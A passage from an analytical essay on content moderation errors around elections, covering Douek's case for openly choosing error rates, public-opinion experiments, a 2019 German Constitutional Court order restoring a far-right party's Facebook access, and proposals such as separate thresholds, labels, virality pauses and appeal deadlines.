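Platforms can speed up reporting near an election without lowering their threshold for removing posts. During Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a monitoring group could flag suspicious posts to platforms through an EU rapid response system. According to EDMO Ireland, the platforms had no obligation to act on the flags. A flag could get a post reviewed sooner under the same standard for removal.

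### Choosing the errors openly

Douek objects to critics treating each mistake as proof that a platform should simply try harder. Her main example is Facebook's ban on ads for medical masks in March 2020. The software blocked volunteers sewing masks for hospitals, while some mask sellers got their ads through. Any ban at that scale would have produced both kinds of error. She thinks the useful questions are which error rates are acceptable and whether Facebook should have preferred to block some volunteers or let some sellers through.

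She argues that platforms already choose how many wrong removals to accept. When their moderators went home in 2020, platforms relied more on software and warned users to expect more wrong removals. They could have used less software and left more violations up, but they chose not to because unmoderated services would have filled with spam and dangerous falsehoods. Lawmakers make a similar choice when they set short deadlines for removal, which push platforms to delete too much, though they rarely acknowledge this in the laws.

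In her view, American free-speech law has traditionally preferred to avoid wrongly silencing anyone, even when the consequences are serious. She wants platforms to weigh the harm of wrong removals against the harm of leaving content up, which doesn't always mean removing more. Cloudflare, an internet services company, faced a similar choice with a tool that detects images of child abuse. Looser matching finds more of these images but also produces false alarms that can overwhelm investigators. Cloudflare let its customers set their own matching thresholds.

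Douek recognises that platforms could use the inevitability of error as an excuse. In 2020, Facebook left up an event page that urged people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, which was 66% of all event reports that day. The company had described a failure of its reporting system as a single mistake. Douek therefore asks for published error rates, outside audits, a reliable way to appeal, and use of the mildest measure that will work.

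Her approach is the most convincing of the three, because EFF and the defenders of emergency measures each prefer one kind of error too, and she asks everyone to state that preference. But it has a gap near elections, because a platform could announce an error rate of 1%, keep to it, and still suspend a candidate's main account on the last day. Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) argues that lawmakers should concentrate on the design of moderation systems, because correcting individual errors isn't enough. That makes sense for millions of ordinary posts, but a campaign also needs someone who can correct an error in its own case before the polls close.

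### What the public prefers

Surveys could help to decide how much weight to give each kind of moderation error, but the best-known experiments only partly address this. In *Resolving Content Moderation Dilemmas Between Free Speech and Harmful Misinformation* (2023), Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues showed 2,564 Americans descriptions of false posts and the harm they had caused, varying details such as who had posted them and how often that person had done so before. Respondents chose to remove the post in 69% of cases of election denial, 71% of cases of Holocaust denial and 58% of cases of climate change denial. They were more willing to remove posts than to suspend accounts, and more willing to remove a post when the harm was severe. Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts or suspend accounts.

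*Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on rude, intolerant and threatening posts, with 5,130 and 3,734 participants. People took the severity of a post and its target into account, but overall demand for moderation was limited.

The results are compatible, because one study concerned harmful falsehoods and the other mostly concerned abuse. They suggest that the public would accept different thresholds for different harms. However, neither study shows how many legitimate posts people would give up to catch a violation. The 69% only measures how often respondents chose to remove a post they knew was false. A better experiment would ask them to choose between a system that wrongly removes 100 legitimate posts and misses 50 false ones, and a system that wrongly removes 20 and misses 150. Someone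 who found the two equally good would be treating 80 wrong removals as equal to 100 missed false posts. Respondents should choose without knowing which party's posts are at risk, since people may tolerate errors more easily when they affect the other party.

### A German court compares the possible mistakes

A German court ruled on a dispute between Facebook and a political party before an election without first settling who was right. In January 2019, the Third Way (Der III. Weg), a small far-right party, shared an article on Facebook claiming that foreign asylum seekers "sometimes express their gratitude by violence and criminal offences". Facebook treated the post as hate speech, restricted its visibility and blocked the party from posting for 30 days. After the party objected, Facebook disabled its profile. Lower courts refused to intervene.

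On 22 May, four days before Germans voted in the European election, the Federal Constitutional Court (2019) ordered Facebook to restore the party's access until the election was over. It is unclear from the court's summary whether software had flagged the article. The judges thought that the party's claim was not obviously hopeless, but that it raised difficult questions they could not answer in an urgent proceeding. They therefore compared the harm of wrongly ordering Facebook to restore access with the harm of wrongly refusing to do so.

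| | The party later wins its case | The party later loses its case |
|---|---|---|
| **Court refuses the order** | The party has wrongly lost its page for the election | No mistake |
| **Court grants the order** | No mistake | Facebook has had to host a page it was entitled to close |

The judges found that wrongly keeping the party off Facebook would clearly do more harm than wrongly making Facebook host it. Facebook advertised that more than 30 million people in Germany used its service every month, so the party would have lost an essential way to reach voters.

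The method resembles the break-even calculation with p set at about one half. When neither outcome is much more likely, the decision depends on which mistake would do more harm. The court also kept the remedy short, which limited the harm if it was wrong.

The court expressly left open whether and how far the constitutional right to equality binds social networks, and it did not decide whether the article was hate speech. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News incorrectly described the order as establishing that platforms must treat all parties equally.

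A week earlier, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Erlass einer einstweiligen Anordnung bzgl der Ausstrahlung eines Wahlwerbespots der NPD* (2019) had protected another far-right party's broadcast advertising. Broadcasters could refuse an election advert only for an evident and weighty breach of criminal law, and had to judge the advert itself, not the party's wider programme. An automated system applying this standard would need a very high threshold for removing campaign material. But broadcasters receive few enough party adverts for lawyers to read each one, which no platform can do for every supporter's post.

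### Alternatives to a single threshold

The simplest improvement is to set separate thresholds for different harms. If missing a false polling date is nine times as bad as wrongly removing a legitimate post about polling dates, the threshold for removal is 0.1. If wrongly removing an angry slogan is nine times as bad as missing one that breaks the rules, the threshold is 0.9. Each rule then needs its own test samples in every language, which costs money. The categories can also be abused. A government could press a platform to treat criticism of the election authority as false voting information, and a dishonest campaign could phrase a false instruction as a joke or an opinion to get the higher threshold. The low threshold should therefore cover only narrow claims that reviewers can check, such as the date of the vote. Even official information can be wrong or out of date, as Facebook found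 when health advice on masks changed.

A platform can also label a doubtful post and leave it up. Suppose each post's score is the probability that it breaks the rules, and a wrong removal and a missed violation each do 4 units of harm. Without labels, the platform should remove posts that score above 0.5. If a wrong label does only 1 unit of harm, and a label on a false post reduces its harm from 4 units to 2, labelling is the best choice for scores between about 0.33 and 0.6. If readers ignore the label, labelling is never the best choice.

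*Robust Content Moderation* (Kominers and Shapiro, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for caution about relying on labels. In its model, a platform can guarantee a change in people's behavior only by removing information, because a reader who distrusts the platform can disregard a warning and act on the original claim. Labels may still work in practice, since many voters may trust a link to the election authority. (Kominers is a research partner at a16z crypto, an investor in social media platforms.) Labels can also be abused. A platform can damage a campaign without removing any posts by labeling one candidate's claims more strictly than another's.

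Slowing a post's spread gives reviewers time to check it. *Design By Democracy Summary*, from the American advocacy group Accountable Tech, proposes "virality circuit breakers" that flag fast-spreading posts and briefly stop the platform's algorithms from promoting them. The pause also slows accurate news. A six-hour pause, for example, matters little a month before a vote but takes up a quarter of the last day. Opponents could trigger the pause by using bots to share a candidate's video rapidly, so the platform would need to ignore suspicious shares when it measures how fast a post is spreading.

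Meta already has people review some accounts before acting against them, under a system called cross-check. Extending this to every registered candidate and established civic group would prevent some of the most damaging errors. It would also require reviewers around the clock and give listed accounts more time to spread a false polling date or a threat. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a Historic Election Year* calls for tough sanctions for repeat offenders and faster human review of political speech that incites violence.

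Meta could register candidates from official ballot lists, so its staff wouldn't choose whom to protect. Civic groups are harder to register because someone has to decide which ones qualify, and a fraudster could invent one. For suspected hijacking or payment fraud, it is safer to act first and review quickly, as under the two-hour rule for presidential campaigns' ad accounts in Brazil.

A 24-hour limit for deciding appeals in the last weeks before a vote would also help volunteers who aren't on any list. If 10,000 people a day appealed over election posts and each case took three minutes, the platform would need about 63 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. It would also need a way to recognise election posts, or it would have to review every appeal within 24 hours.

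It is difficult to decide what should happen to a post when the deadline for reviewing its appeal passes. If the platform restores the post automatically, spammers can file thousands of appeals and wait. If the post stays down, the platform faces no consequence for missing the deadline. One compromise is to restore a post automatically only if its author has a clean record and the alleged violation is minor, while suspected threats and false voting instructions stay down until a person has looked at them. Reviewers under time pressure may also approve whatever the software decided, so somebody should recheck a sample of the appeals they reject.

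**Published error rates.** Platforms can't set these thresholds or deadlines sensibly without knowing how often the software is wrong about political posts. The main cost of measuring this is paying native speakers to check samples in each language close to the vote. Publishing too much detail could help spammers find the weakest classifiers, and a platform could still lower its reported error rate by broadening a rule. Douek suggests audits like those in banking, where auditors check that a bank has proper systems and don't punish it for every unlawful transaction. Auditors could see the exact thresholds in confidence while the public saw the error rates. Auditors could also compare the errors made against each candidate before the next election.
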